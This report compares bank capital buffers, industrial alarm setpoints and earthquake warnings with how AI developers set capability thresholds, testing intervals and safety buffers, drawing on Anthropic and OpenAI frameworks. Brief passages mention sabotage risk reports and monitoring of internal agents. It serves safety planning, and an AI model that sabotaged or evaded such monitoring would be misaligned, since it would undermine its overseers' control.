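The COVID-19 pandemic threatened banks for reasons unrelated to excess credit, so the gap could not have warned of it. Regulators that had already raised their buffers could release them straight away. Sweden cut its buffer from 2.5% to zero, and the UK, which had planned to reach 2% that December, cut its buffer from 1% to zero. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer (2020), who surveyed 33 countries, describe this as the first time regulators widely used the buffer in a downturn.

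Regulators without such a buffer had to give banks relief in other ways. The Dutch central bank, for example, lowered a different requirement for the country's three largest banks and promised to introduce a 2% countercyclical buffer once the crisis had eased.

Sweden's regulator judged that the release had helped, and a year later it adopted a policy of keeping a buffer in normal times. How much the releases contributed to lending is hard to determine, because governments and central banks were also supporting the economy. But the capital was available, even though nobody had raised it with a pandemic in mind.

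### A buffer for normal times

Under the original approach, a country might have no capital buffer until credit looked excessive. A "positive neutral" buffer is above zero even when risks are neither low nor high. The Basel Committee says one of the main reasons to adopt it is uncertainty in recognising risks, which may otherwise lead regulators to build a buffer too late or make it too small. A positive neutral buffer also gives regulators more capital to release after a shock. In its 2022 *Newsletter on positive cycle-neutral countercyclical capital buffer rates*, the committee supports countries that choose this approach and notes that banks may be reluctant to use a buffer in a crisis unless the regulator explicitly releases it.

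By November 2024, at least 17 countries and territories had adopted a positive neutral buffer or were introducing one:

| Target in normal times | Countries and territories |
|---|---|
| 2% | Netherlands, Poland, Sweden, United Kingdom |
| 1.5% | Ireland |
| 1% | Australia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Estonia, Hong Kong, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia, South Africa (proposed), Spain |
| 0.5% | Greece |

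Most regulators gave banks more than a year to reach the target buffer or let them raise it in steps. The Czech Republic planned four steps over two years. Banks can then build the buffer from profits without having to cut lending. A more general advantage of permanent safeguards is that regulators can introduce them when they would cause little disruption, whereas a warning sign may come at a bad time.

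Regulators have mostly based the rates on past losses and simulated downturns. One method the European Central Bank is developing suggests about 1.3% for the euro area. A normal-times buffer is not meant to cover the worst case. The Bank of England's analysis suggests that in 2007 British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5 to 5% to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. The current 2% would have provided roughly half of that, so the regulator would still have had to recognise the boom and require the rest in time.

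The main objection is that, in standard economic models, higher capital requirements reduce lending and economic activity, although the effect is smaller if banks build up the capital early, while they are profitable. Unlike most countries, the UK reduced other requirements when it raised its normal-times buffer from 1% to 2%, which avoided much of the cost. Banks' total capacity to absorb losses stayed broadly unchanged, but more of it could be released in a crisis.

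A permanent buffer could also make officials less careful about reading the indicators. If banks already hold 2%, officials can more easily put off an unpopular decision to ask for more. The new systems still require officials to judge the level of risk. Spain's central bank, for instance, uses 16 main indicators to decide whether risk is low, standard or high. But "standard" leaves a lot of room for judgement, and we won't know whether officials will raise buffers above the normal level in time until there is another credit boom.

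Some countries also faced a legal obstacle because their rules allowed a buffer only when credit was excessive. Hong Kong, for example, had to change its law in 2023. A rule that permits a safeguard only after a warning sign may create the same problem when the sign proves unreliable.

### Capital buffers and AI safeguards

Bank regulators kept the warning sign and added a permanent minimum. The minimum protects against shocks that come without warning, and regulators use the sign to decide when to require more. An AI developer could likewise combine standing safeguards with if-then commitments. It could also copy Drehmann and Juselius's test by checking how accurate a warning sign is while there is still enough time to respond before the harm. A capability test that becomes reliable only a month before a model is dangerous would score well if its accuracy were judged over a long window,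 but it would leave too little time to build safeguards.

The comparison is weaker for the safeguards themselves. Capital absorbs losses whatever their cause, so a buffer that regulators built against a housing bust could help in a pandemic. AI safeguards are often more specific, and a filter for biology questions does nothing to stop a cyberattack. A developer therefore can't assume that safeguards built for known dangers will cover one it hasn't thought of.

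Banking and AI also differ in timescale. The crises in Drehmann and Juselius's sample occurred about once every 20 to 25 years in each country, after credit had built up over several years. If AI keeps to METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the 12 months' notice that banks receive would cover more than three doublings. Bank regulators can also learn from one crisis before the next, while a developer trying to prevent a single catastrophe may not get a second chance.

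The Basel rules also limit the disadvantage of acting first. When a country raises its countercyclical buffer, foreign banks must hold the same buffer against their lending there, up to a rate of 2.5%. This gives banks from less cautious countries less of an advantage over domestic ones. AI developers have no equivalent rule. When Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, it cited the danger of pausing while competitors continued.

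## How do engineers set alarms and inspections when warning time is uncertain?

Engineers who look after pumps, fuel tanks and nuclear reactors face the same problem as bank regulators, but they have weeks or minutes to act rather than years. They have also seen far more failures, from which they have worked out rules for how often to inspect a machine and where to set an alarm. The better rules start from the shortest likely warning time, because the average is a poor guide to faults that develop quickly.

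### From first sign to failure

Airlines once overhauled equipment at fixed ages, believing that more frequent overhauls gave better protection. According to WBDG, a guide for building engineers, F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines concluded that an age limit by itself has "little or no effect on the failure rate". They had led the airline's work on a maintenance programme for the Boeing 747, and in 1978 the US Department of Defense had United publish their maintenance method, according to Reliamag's *P-F Curve Fundamentals*. Engineers who use it look for signs that a particular machine has begun to fail.

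The P–F interval is the time from the first detectable sign of a failure (P, for potential failure) to the failure itself (F), so it is the lead time of the warning sign. Assetivity's *Introduction to the PF interval* gives the example of an overheating bearing. P is the moment when an inspector could first measure a temperature of 65°C, and F is the moment when the bearing seizes. The interval depends on the inspection method and the alarm level as well as on the bearing. An alarm level of 60°C would give a longer interval but also more false alarms from healthy bearings.

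The conventional advice, according to Reliabilityweb's *RCM on condition task interval determination*, is to space inspections at half the P–F interval, the time between when a fault becomes detectable and when the part fails. Suppose a bearing's P–F interval is always six weeks. A mechanic who inspects it every six weeks will find every fault, but perhaps only an hour before the bearing seizes. If he inspects every three weeks, he will always have at least three weeks left to act. Engineers call this minimum the net P–F interval. Reliabilityweb's conditions for the advice include a net interval long enough to be useful and a reasonably consistent P–F interval.

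To see how much consistency matters, let G(x) be the probability that the P–F interval is shorter than x. Let T be the time between inspections and r the response time. A fault can become detectable at any point between two inspections, so

late rate = the average of G(x) from x = r to x = r + T.

Suppose the factory needs two weeks to order and fit a new bearing, and the median P–F interval is six weeks. The table uses lognormal intervals with the same narrow and wide spreads as the earlier AI lead-time examples.

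| Inspections | Late rate if the interval is always 6 weeks | Late rate with σ = 0.2 | Late rate with σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 weeks (the half rule) | 0% | 3% | 25% |
| Every 2 weeks | 0% | under 1% | 19% |
| Every week | 0% | under 1% | 14% |
| Continuous | 0% | under 1% | 8% |

The half rule works well under the narrow spread of warning times, but under the wide one, a quarter of the bearings seize before the factory can replace them. More inspections reduce that share, but not below 8%, because 8% of bearings seize within two weeks of the first sign.

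Sensemore's *PF interval calculator*, from a company that sells monitoring equipment, has a better rule. It subtracts the response time from the P–F interval and divides the rest by the number of inspections wanted. Two inspections means one every two weeks. Three means one about every nine days, which allows for a skipped round when the machine is unavailable. But the six-week P–F interval is still a typical value, and under the wide spread the two-week schedule is late 19% of the time.

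Assetivity therefore advises leaving less time between inspections than the shortest likely P–F interval. Under the wide spread, one P–F interval in twenty is shorter than 1.6 weeks. A factory that takes two weeks to respond can't save those bearings, however often it inspects. If it keeps a spare bearing in stock and can fit it within four days, weekly inspections will catch the problem too late only about 2% of the time.

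### Estimating the interval from inspection records

Sensemore says the P–F interval is usually an estimate, and suggests that a plant can build up its own figures within a year or two by recording when faults first show and when parts fail. Few faults provide both dates, however. Once an inspector finds a fault, the plant replaces the part, so it never learns when the part would have failed. When a part fails between inspections, nobody saw the fault begin.

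Delay-time modelling gets round this problem. The delay time is the P–F interval treated as a random quantity, and the method estimates its distribution from when failures happen relative to the last inspection. Suppose new faults arise at a steady rate of λ per week and inspections find every fault that is present. Right after an inspection the machines have no faults, so a failure t weeks later must come from a fault that arose within those t weeks. The failure rate at that point is

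λ × G(t),

where G(t) is the share of delay times shorter than t. If failures are rare just after an inspection and climb steeply towards the next one, few delay times are very short.

For example, ten similar production lines have inspections every four weeks for 40 weeks, which makes 100 inspection cycles. The factory records 200 faults in all, or 50 for each of the four weeks in the cycle. Inspectors find 150 of them, and the other 50 cause failures:

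| Week after the last inspection | Failures | Divided by 50 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 6% | about 6% of delay times are shorter than half a week |
| Second | 10 | 20% | about 20% are shorter than 1.5 weeks |
| Third | 16 | 32% | about 32% are shorter than 2.5 weeks |
| Fourth | 21 | 42% | about 42% are shorter than 3.5 weeks |

The factory has estimated the lower part of the distribution without observing any delay from start to finish. It knows almost nothing about delays longer than four weeks, but faults with such delays will still be there at the next inspection. The first row is the weak point because it is based on only three failures, although it matters most for fast faults.

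The method also depends on how reliably inspectors find faults. Faults they overlook may cause failures soon after the inspection, and an analyst who assumes perfect inspections will conclude that short delays are more common than they are. Analysts can estimate the share of overlooked faults from the same records, but this requires records of more failures.

AI developers could keep similar records. Each time users discover a dangerous ability after release, the developer would note how much time had passed since its last test for that ability. Even a table as rough as this one would take many such discoveries to fill in.

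### Where to put the alarm

A continuous sensor removes the wait between inspections, and the engineer then has to choose its alarm level. On 11 December 2005, a level gauge failed while a tank was filling with petrol at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, and the tank's independent high-level switch failed too. Petrol overflowed from the roof and formed a large vapour cloud, which exploded. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the type of high-level switch originally fitted to tanks of that age could not be checked.

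The British guidance that followed, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, works backwards from the level at which a tank would overflow or suffer damage. With an allowance for error added, the calculation is

set point = limit − (rate of rise × response time) − measurement error.

In one of the guidance's examples, a tank with a floating roof has a highest safe level of 20.4 metres. The liquid can rise at 2.43 metres an hour, and the company allows ten minutes for a response, based on timed emergency drills. The level can rise 0.4 metres in that time, so the final alarm has to sound at 20.0 metres. An earlier alarm sounds at 19.6 metres, and normal filling stops at 19.2. The example leaves out the last term of the formula. If the gauge could read five centimetres too low, the final alarm would have to be at 19.95 metres.

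The final alarm gets its own ten minutes because the guidance assumes that the response to the earlier alarm has failed. Someone may have closed the wrong valve and may now have to find one that people seldom use. In another example, the liquid rises about as fast, but an automatic system can stop the flow within two minutes. This faster response allows the system's set point to be only eight centimetres below the limit, so the company can use more of the tank.

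The guidance tells companies to use the worst combination of filling rate and response time. A slower tank can need a larger margin than the fastest one if someone has to walk to it and the fastest tank has a valve that an operator can close from the control room. Using averages would be dangerous. Suppose the tank with the floating roof usually fills at 1.6 metres an hour and operators usually respond in six minutes. Those figures give a margin of 16 centimetres. On a day when the liquid rises at full speed, it would cover that margin in four minutes, two minutes before operators usually respond.

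Response time includes noticing the alarm, working out what is wrong and acting. Walking through the task with the operators gives a minimum time, and the guidance adds time for uncertainty, hesitation and communication problems. Operators may hesitate if they fear criticism for shutting down an operation. The guidance also rules out using the high-level alarm to control routine filling. If operators always fill the tank until the alarm sounds, they use up part of the margin before anything goes wrong, and they can no longer treat the alarm as a sign of a problem.

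Two standards apply this reasoning to alarms throughout the process industries. The International Society of Automation's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016; first edition 2009), usually known as ISA-18.2, covers all alarms that operators receive through a plant's control system. Its international counterpart, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), describes the main function of an alarm system as notifying operators of abnormal conditions and supporting their response. The IEC standard has separate entries for the alarm set point, the consequence threshold and the allowable response time. It also requires a justification for each alarm and includes a step for removing alarms that can't be justified.

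### Measurement error in reactors

Nuclear engineers pay particular attention to the last term of the formula. In the mid-1970s, US nuclear plants reported many incidents in which nobody had allowed enough for drift, the slow change in an instrument's readings. The industry wrote a standard in response, according to ISA (2000). The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses the 2018 edition of that standard.

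For a rising quantity such as pressure, the method uses three levels. The safety limit is the value the reactor must not exceed. The analytical limit is lower, which leaves room for the pressure to keep rising while the protective system acts. The trip set point, where automatic protection starts, is lower still, to allow for instrument error.

Engineers must be 95% confident that their allowance covers 95% of random errors. This is much stricter than covering 95% of the errors in a small sample. An engineer who makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution needs 59 measurements before the largest error can serve as the allowance. By the same calculation, there is only a 26% chance that the shortest of the six completed AI intervals falls within the shortest 5% of all such intervals. Under the nuclear standard, engineers with too little data must choose a bounding value, which the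 error should not exceed, and document their reasons. An AI developer following this standard would have to do the same for its lead times.

Assuming that successive changes are correlated can double the allowance for instrument drift. Suppose a manufacturer expects an instrument to drift by up to 0.25% of its range in six months, but the plant will recalibrate it only after 24 months. The allowance should be 1% if the drift always goes in the same direction, but the usual square-root rule gives 0.5% if each six-month change is independent of the last. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff and outside parties have discussed which method is appropriate.

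Plants also check the trip settings during regular tests. If a setting has moved outside its expected range, in either direction, engineers must find out whether the instrument is working properly before they return it to service. Even a shift that makes the trip happen sooner can be a sign of a faulty instrument.

### Earthquake alerts

A growing earthquake may stop by itself, unlike a tank that is filling too high, which will overflow unless somebody stops it. Early warning systems detect an earthquake near its source and send out alerts that travel faster than the shaking. Mexico has operated such a system since 1991 and Japan since 2007. The alerts can give people time to take cover, but waiting until strong shaking is certain leaves very little of that time.

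Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of earthquake early warning*, calculated how much warning a perfect system could give. This hypothetical system measures an earthquake's location and current size with no delay for sending or processing data. It can't predict the final size, because large and small earthquakes start in the same way. For each place, a standard equation gives the magnitude that would produce a given level of shaking there. The system sends an alert as soon as it can determine that the earthquake will reach that magnitude, and the warning time is the time from the alert until the shaking arrives.

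The most favourable case is a large earthquake that starts far away and moves towards a city. Minson and colleagues modelled a magnitude 8 earthquake that starts off the northern California coast and ruptures the San Andreas fault southwards to San Francisco. Shaking is measured as a percentage of g, the acceleration due to gravity. The last column subtracts five seconds because, in their example, a real system might need two seconds to issue the alert and its user might need three to act on it.

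| Predicted shaking that triggers the alert | Warning in San Francisco | Time to spare after 5 seconds of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of g (light) | 48 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 5% of g | 33 seconds | 28 seconds |
| 10% of g | 19 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 20% of g (very strong) | 8 seconds | 3 seconds |

An earthquake causes very strong shaking only if it is large, which takes time to develop, or very close, which leaves little time before its waves arrive. In this scenario, the system can't predict shaking of 20% of g in San Francisco until about 67 seconds after the earthquake starts, when it has reached magnitude 7.7 and the rupture has come much closer to the city. In a similar scenario without local differences in soil, nearly 90% of the places that feel shaking of 2% of g get some warning of it, and 17% get more than a minute, but no place gets more than seven seconds' warning of shaking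 at 20% of g.

People who want more time before strong shaking therefore have to respond to predictions of weak shaking, and many of those alerts will be needless. In the San Francisco scenario, the first alert goes out when the earthquake reaches about magnitude 7.2. As a rule, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, so roughly 70% of those that reach 7.2 will stop before 7.7. Someone who waits for the 20% prediction avoids these false alarms but loses 40 seconds of warning.

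Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how disruptive the response is. Train operators can slow their trains after an alert and speed up again if nothing happens. Other easy responses, according to USGS's *Earthquake early warning*, include taking cover, putting down hazardous chemicals and moving away from warehouse racks. Minson and colleagues suggest that the system may be of no use to people for whom a needless alert is very disruptive. Their follow-up, *The limits of earthquake early warning accuracy and best alerting strategy* (Minson, Baltay Sundstrom and colleagues, 2019), also allowed for errors in predicting the shaking. The best overall strategy was still to send alerts at levels of shaking far below those that cause damage, which minimises missed alerts but produces many false ones. This strategy works only if people keep responding after false alerts.

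An AI developer that wants earlier warning also has to respond to weaker signs. This is practical if its first response, like slowing a train, causes little disruption. For example, it could run more tests or assign a few engineers to a safeguard.

### A sign that comes too late for slow remedies

Lower alert levels can't help if the warning sign appears late. Ecologists have studied this problem in regime shifts, which are abrupt, lasting changes in an ecosystem, such as the collapse of a fish population. As some ecosystems approach such a shift, they take longer to recover from disturbances. Population size then varies more, and each measurement resembles the one before it more closely. Both changes can serve as warning signs.

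Reinette Biggs, Stephen Carpenter and William Brock used a model of a sport fishery to test whether warning signs of a shift come in time. The abstract, reproduced by Landscape Partnership, describes two causes of a shift. Anglers may take too many fish, which the authorities can stop quickly, or shoreline building may destroy habitat, which can recover only gradually. In both cases, large increases in the warning signs appeared only once the shift had begun, according to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010).

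If angling was the cause, reducing it once the sign appeared could still prevent the collapse, provided the authorities acted very fast. If shoreline development was the cause, restoration had to begin at least 45 years before the shift (Environmental Research Web, 2009). Waiting for the sign would therefore delay restoration by at least 45 years, and a sign that appeared ten years earlier would still leave it at least 35 years late.

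The 45 years come from one model, and the signs may be less dependable in nature. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* distinguishes several kinds of abrupt change, and an ecosystem's recovery should slow before only some of them. Biggs and colleagues recommend that managers define critical levels of an indicator and act when it reaches them, instead of waiting to detect a change in it. They also call for faster decisions, though habitat would still need decades to recover.

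AI safeguards also differ in how long they take. A developer can restrict access to its model within hours of a late warning, as the authorities can restrict angling. Securing the model's weights takes longer, as shoreline restoration does. If the only dependable sign appears once the dangerous model already exists, the developer has to start the security work before seeing that sign.

### What AI developers don't have

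The tank formula works because the engineer knows how fast the pump can raise the liquid and how high it can rise before the tank overflows. AI developers don't know the equivalent figures as well, because progress has sped up and companies revise their thresholds. They can use the same formula for an AI threshold, but the margin has to allow for the possibility that the limit is in the wrong place and that progress may get faster.

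Maintenance engineers can also learn by letting the same kind of part fail many times. The factory in the delay-time example learned from 50 failures in 40 weeks, each of which required a repair. Earthquakes are less frequent and much more harmful, but Minson and colleagues still had 48,841 recordings from 1,875 earthquakes to check when strong shaking arrives. AI developers have only a handful of warning intervals to learn from, and they can't let catastrophes happen to collect more.

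Thermometers and level gauges measure the quantity engineers care about, or something with a known physical relation to it. A model's test score has no fixed relation to the harm the model could do. AI developers also have to replace a test once every new model passes it, whereas engineers can recalibrate a gauge that drifts.

Instruments fail too, and since Buncefield the British guidance has called for an overfill system physically and electrically separate from the ordinary gauge. It also requires regular tests of that system, because a switch can sit idle for years with an unnoticed fault. AI developers can copy both precautions by having a second team assess each model with different methods, and by checking whether their tests detect a dangerous ability in a model already known to have it.

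## Where should an AI threshold sit, and how large should the safety buffer be?

An AI developer can set an alert threshold with the fuel-tank formula, but it must also allow for the wait until the next test and for abilities that people discover after testing. Anthropic put a number on its safety buffer in 2023 and dropped it a year later because it couldn't measure the buffer reliably.

### Buffers and evaluation intervals in the frameworks

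Anthropic (2023) based the first version of its policy on effective computing power, which counts better training methods as well as more computing. A method that gets the same result from half the computation counts as a doubling. The company planned to test a model each time its effective computing power grew fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that a model would trigger the tests at a sixth of the effective computing power that would make it dangerous.

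In the worst case under the fourfold rule, a model is just below the trigger at one test and at four times the trigger at the next. With a sixfold buffer, that leaves it a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. In an illustration from Anthropic's current policy, computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, so effective computing power grows ninefold. At that rate, the whole buffer lasts 9.8 months and the last factor of 1.5 lasts 2.2 months.

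Growth within a single training run is much faster. Suppose a run uses computing power at a steady rate for 120 days, and the finished model would just reach the dangerous level. The run has used a sixth of its total computing power by day 20 and two-thirds by day 80, so a test on day 80 leaves 40 days. That may be enough to finish the tests while training continues, which was the buffer's stated purpose. It isn't enough to build safeguards that take four months, so the developer would have to pause.

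OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for testing often enough to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including after every major algorithmic breakthrough and whenever effective computing power more than doubled. At ninefold annual growth, a doubling takes 3.8 months. The framework gave no figure for a buffer. It divided each risk into four levels, from low to critical, and required some safeguards once OpenAI forecast that a model would reach a particular level. OpenAI's reason was that measures such as stronger security need adequate lead time.

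Anthropic kept its figures for about a year. The October 2024 entry in its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) reviews how well the company had followed the first version. It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. In one area of risk, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but acknowledged that it might need quantitative predictions later.

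Anthropic then replaced the sixfold buffer with a requirement for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities. It also extended the three-month interval to six months, because the shorter deadline had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thoroughness. By May 2025, its policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other techniques, whichever came first. The company aimed to finish the assessment and reach a decision within about a month. If it couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the threshold as crossed.

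The version in force since July 2026 has no numerical buffer or fixed testing interval. Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models' abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. It must also publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones in certain areas, such as sabotage by the model. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version as current on 2 December.

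OpenAI's rules are changing too. Its April 2025 framework calls for automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, supplemented by periodic in-depth checks. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. OpenAI still used the 2025 definition of Critical when it rated Astra in September.

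| Framework | When an assessment is due | Safety buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every fourfold rise in effective computing power, and every 3 months | Sixfold, in effective computing power |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Every rise of more than twofold, and every major algorithmic breakthrough | No figure, but forecasts also trigger safeguards |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Every fourfold rise, or 6 months of other improvements | No figure; the model must be "sufficiently far" below the threshold |
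| Google, 2026 | At regular intervals, and after a significant jump in capabilities | Alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than critical levels |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk Report every 3–6 months, with extra analyses for some models | No figure |

### What a longer interval costs

Anthropic responded to a three-day delay by adding three months to the interval. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR now estimates, it grows by about 2% in three days and 78% in three months. Even at the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in March 2025, it grows by 35% in three months.

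The longer interval could still be safer if it makes the tests much better. Suppose that rushed testers find only half of a model's ability, measured in task length, while testers with more time find nearly all of it. The extra time then removes an error of a factor of two, but the longer wait adds a factor of 1.78, so the net gain is small. If rushed testers find 80% of the ability, better testing removes an error of only a factor of 1.25, and the shorter interval is safer.

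Anthropic's review did find that some of the rushed tests lacked basic methods for bringing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Taking the best of several can make a large difference, because an attacker who can recognise a success needs only one. A model that succeeds on 20% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts 89% of the time.

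Developers can avoid part of this trade-off by running quick tests often and thorough ones less often. Under its first policy, Anthropic could use a simple multiple-choice test to determine whether a harder one was necessary. The quick test must catch nearly every model that would fail the thorough one. Otherwise, a developer that runs the quick test every month may still have an effective testing interval of six months.

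### The tank formula for an AI model

Measured in doublings of ability, the formula becomes

buffer = (evaluation interval + response time) / doubling time + measurement error + later discoveries.

Suppose a developer tests every three months and needs four months to get safeguards working. A model may fall just short of the alert threshold at one test, so the buffer has to cover seven months of progress. If capability doubles every seven months, the buffer is one doubling, and the alert threshold should be half the capability threshold. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the buffer is 1.9 doublings, and the alert threshold should be about a quarter of the capability threshold.

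If a developer leaves the alert threshold at half when progress speeds up, its safety buffer shrinks from 7 months to 3.6. Waiting for the next test can take three of those months, which leaves less than three weeks for a response that takes four months.

The last two terms need their own estimates. Suppose the test could understate a model's ability by a factor of 1.5, and users could later double that ability with better prompts and tools. Both figures are invented, and a developer would have to justify its own.

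| Allowance | Doublings needed if ability doubles every 7 months | Doublings needed if ability doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Progress over 7 months | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Measurement error (factor of 1.5) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Later discoveries (factor of 2) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Total as a factor | 6 | 11.5 |

If the capability threshold were a task length of 200 hours, the developer would set the alert threshold at 33 hours under the slower rate and 17 hours under the faster one. METR's estimate for the best public models in November 2026 was 27 hours. A developer using the new, faster rate would therefore already be working on its safeguards, while one still planning with the old rate would have seen no alert.

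Because new models are released at intervals, the first term may need to be larger. With a release every four months, a seven-month period can include two releases. These bring eight months of progress, which at the faster rate is 2.2 doublings instead of 1.9. Testing during training reduces this problem, but a half-trained model may look weak because it hasn't yet had the fine-tuning that brings out its abilities. To address this, Anthropic committed in its first policy to fine-tune models partway through training before testing them.

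Four months is also only a typical response time. With the spread used earlier (σ = 0.5), one response in twenty would take longer than 9.1 months. To cover a response that long plus the three-month wait, the buffer needs 3.4 doublings for progress alone, or a factor of about 10. A faster doubling time would require an even larger buffer. An AI developer has at least as much reason as a fuel depot to plan for a fast rise and a slow response together, because the rate of AI progress has already changed.

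### Abilities that people find after the test

Anthropic's first policy partly allowed for later discoveries in its definition of the threshold. A model counted as dangerous if anyone could make it so with further techniques that cost less than 1% of what its training had cost. The company later dropped that figure and promised to match the effort that realistic attackers would make. Its May 2025 policy included headroom in case someone stole or fine-tuned a model in the months after testing, but the company said such effects were very difficult to estimate. It measured improvements after testing in calendar time because it had no better measure.

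The square-root rule for independent instrument errors doesn't suit later discoveries of better prompts and tools, because these always raise a model's useful ability. The developer should add the allowance for them in full, but it should check what its estimate of progress already includes. If the doubling time comes from models that testers ran with steadily improving tools, a full allowance for better tools counts some of the same improvement twice.

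The allowance should be larger for stolen weights, because a thief can keep them until better techniques appear. Suppose such techniques double a model's useful task length every year. The allowance is then about 0.6 doublings over the seven-month cycle for a model the company can restrict, and two doublings for stolen weights that stay useful for two years. The threshold for security should therefore be lower than the threshold for filters, even before counting the longer time that security takes to build.

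### Computing power, test scores or months?

A developer knows roughly how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, so it can schedule tests in advance and stop at a chosen point. But a buffer measured in computing power depends on capability keeping the same relation to computation. OpenAI said in its April 2025 framework that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training. A developer that counted only raw computation would miss these advances. Effective computing power is meant to include them, but Anthropic described measuring it as an open research question.

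One way to measure it is to see how well a model predicts text. Anthropic suggested this in 2023, and a related measure came up again in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that he suggested perplexity as the shared metric. Perplexity shows how uncertain a model is about what comes next in a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely words. If L is the average prediction error, in the units that researchers use during training,

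perplexity = e^L.

Companies can compare perplexity if they use the same text and account for differences in how their models split it into tokens. Making a model look worse at prediction is also hard to hide if outsiders can run the test. But two models with the same perplexity after their initial training can differ greatly in what they can do after further training or with better tools, so a limit based on perplexity would still need a buffer for capabilities discovered later. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from the end of November, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which perplexity doesn't directly measure.

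Test scores measure the danger more directly, since a test can imitate the harmful task. But equal differences in score can represent very different amounts of progress. Suppose each doubling of ability multiplies the odds of passing a question by e, or about 2.7. Going from 50% to 70% then takes 0.85 doublings, but going from 75% to 95% takes 1.85. At the current doubling time, a 20-point buffer lasts about three months in the first case and nearly seven in the second.

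Chance can also use up much of a score buffer. On a 50-question test, a model with a true pass rate of 70% will score below about 59% one time in twenty. That error of about 11 points is more than half of a 20-point buffer. With 200 questions, the error falls to about 5 points, but adding questions doesn't help if they all leave out the same part of the dangerous task.

A buffer set in months matches what the developer needs, because the time it takes to improve security doesn't depend on the model's score. But no test measures months directly, so the developer has to use a growth rate to convert the buffer into a score or an amount of computing power. If growth then speeds up, the buffer will be too short.

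| Unit of the buffer | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | More computation adds ability at a known rate | New methods add ability with little extra computation |
| Test score | A point of score means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale | Scores bunch up near the maximum, or vary by chance |
| Months | The recent growth rate will continue | Progress speeds up before the next test |

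A developer should fix the buffer in months and recalculate the matching test score at every round. In the example above, it would promise seven months of warning plus its two allowances, then lower the alert threshold from 33 hours to 17 when METR's new estimate came out. It should be slower to raise the threshold again when progress seems to slow, because one weak model may be due to chance, and raising the threshold too soon uses up warning time that the developer can't get back.

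### Choosing the capability threshold

The formula treats the capability threshold as known, but developers are unsure where it should be. In 2023, OpenAI called its own risk levels speculative. If a model might already be dangerous at half the stated level, the developer needs to halve the threshold or add one doubling to the buffer. Halving the threshold is clearer, because a safety buffer that also covers doubts about the threshold will look larger than it is.

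Some thresholds can also be confirmed only after the danger has begun. OpenAI's 2025 framework gives two ways for a model to count as Critical in AI self-improvement. The leading indicator is a superhuman AI research scientist. The lagging indicator is AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up this pace for several months. At Critical, the framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. If "several" means three, AI will have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before the company can confirm the lagging indicator and begin the halt.

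Anthropic has a similar threshold, for AI that doubles the rate of AI progress. The policy allows the company to act when it expects the doubling as well as when it observes it, which could save months. But Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice, and revised it twice between March and August 2026. Under the July revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall rate of progress constant, because Anthropic expects progress to continue at a steady rate instead of accelerating.

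Showing that a model is below a threshold can also become hard well before a model reaches it. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds at the time, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it wanted. It had already decided to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, without waiting for one to cross the threshold. In effect, Anthropic applied one safeguard at a lower level of capability because it could no longer measure well whether a model had reached the higher level.

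### Several thresholds instead of one

Safeguards take different lengths of time to build, so a single alert threshold is too low for some of them and too high for others. Take a capability threshold of 200 hours again, with tests every three months, a doubling time of 3.6 months and no other allowances:

| Safeguard | Time to build | Progress to allow for | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extra filter | 1 month | 4 months | 93 hours |
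| Monitoring of users and internal agents | 4 months | 7 months | 52 hours |
| Security against theft of the weights | 12 months | 15 months | 11 hours |

If the developer starts everything at 52 hours, it will finish the filter three months early and the security work eight months late. If it starts everything at 11 hours, it will finish on time, but the filter may refuse harmless requests for nearly a year before anyone needs it.

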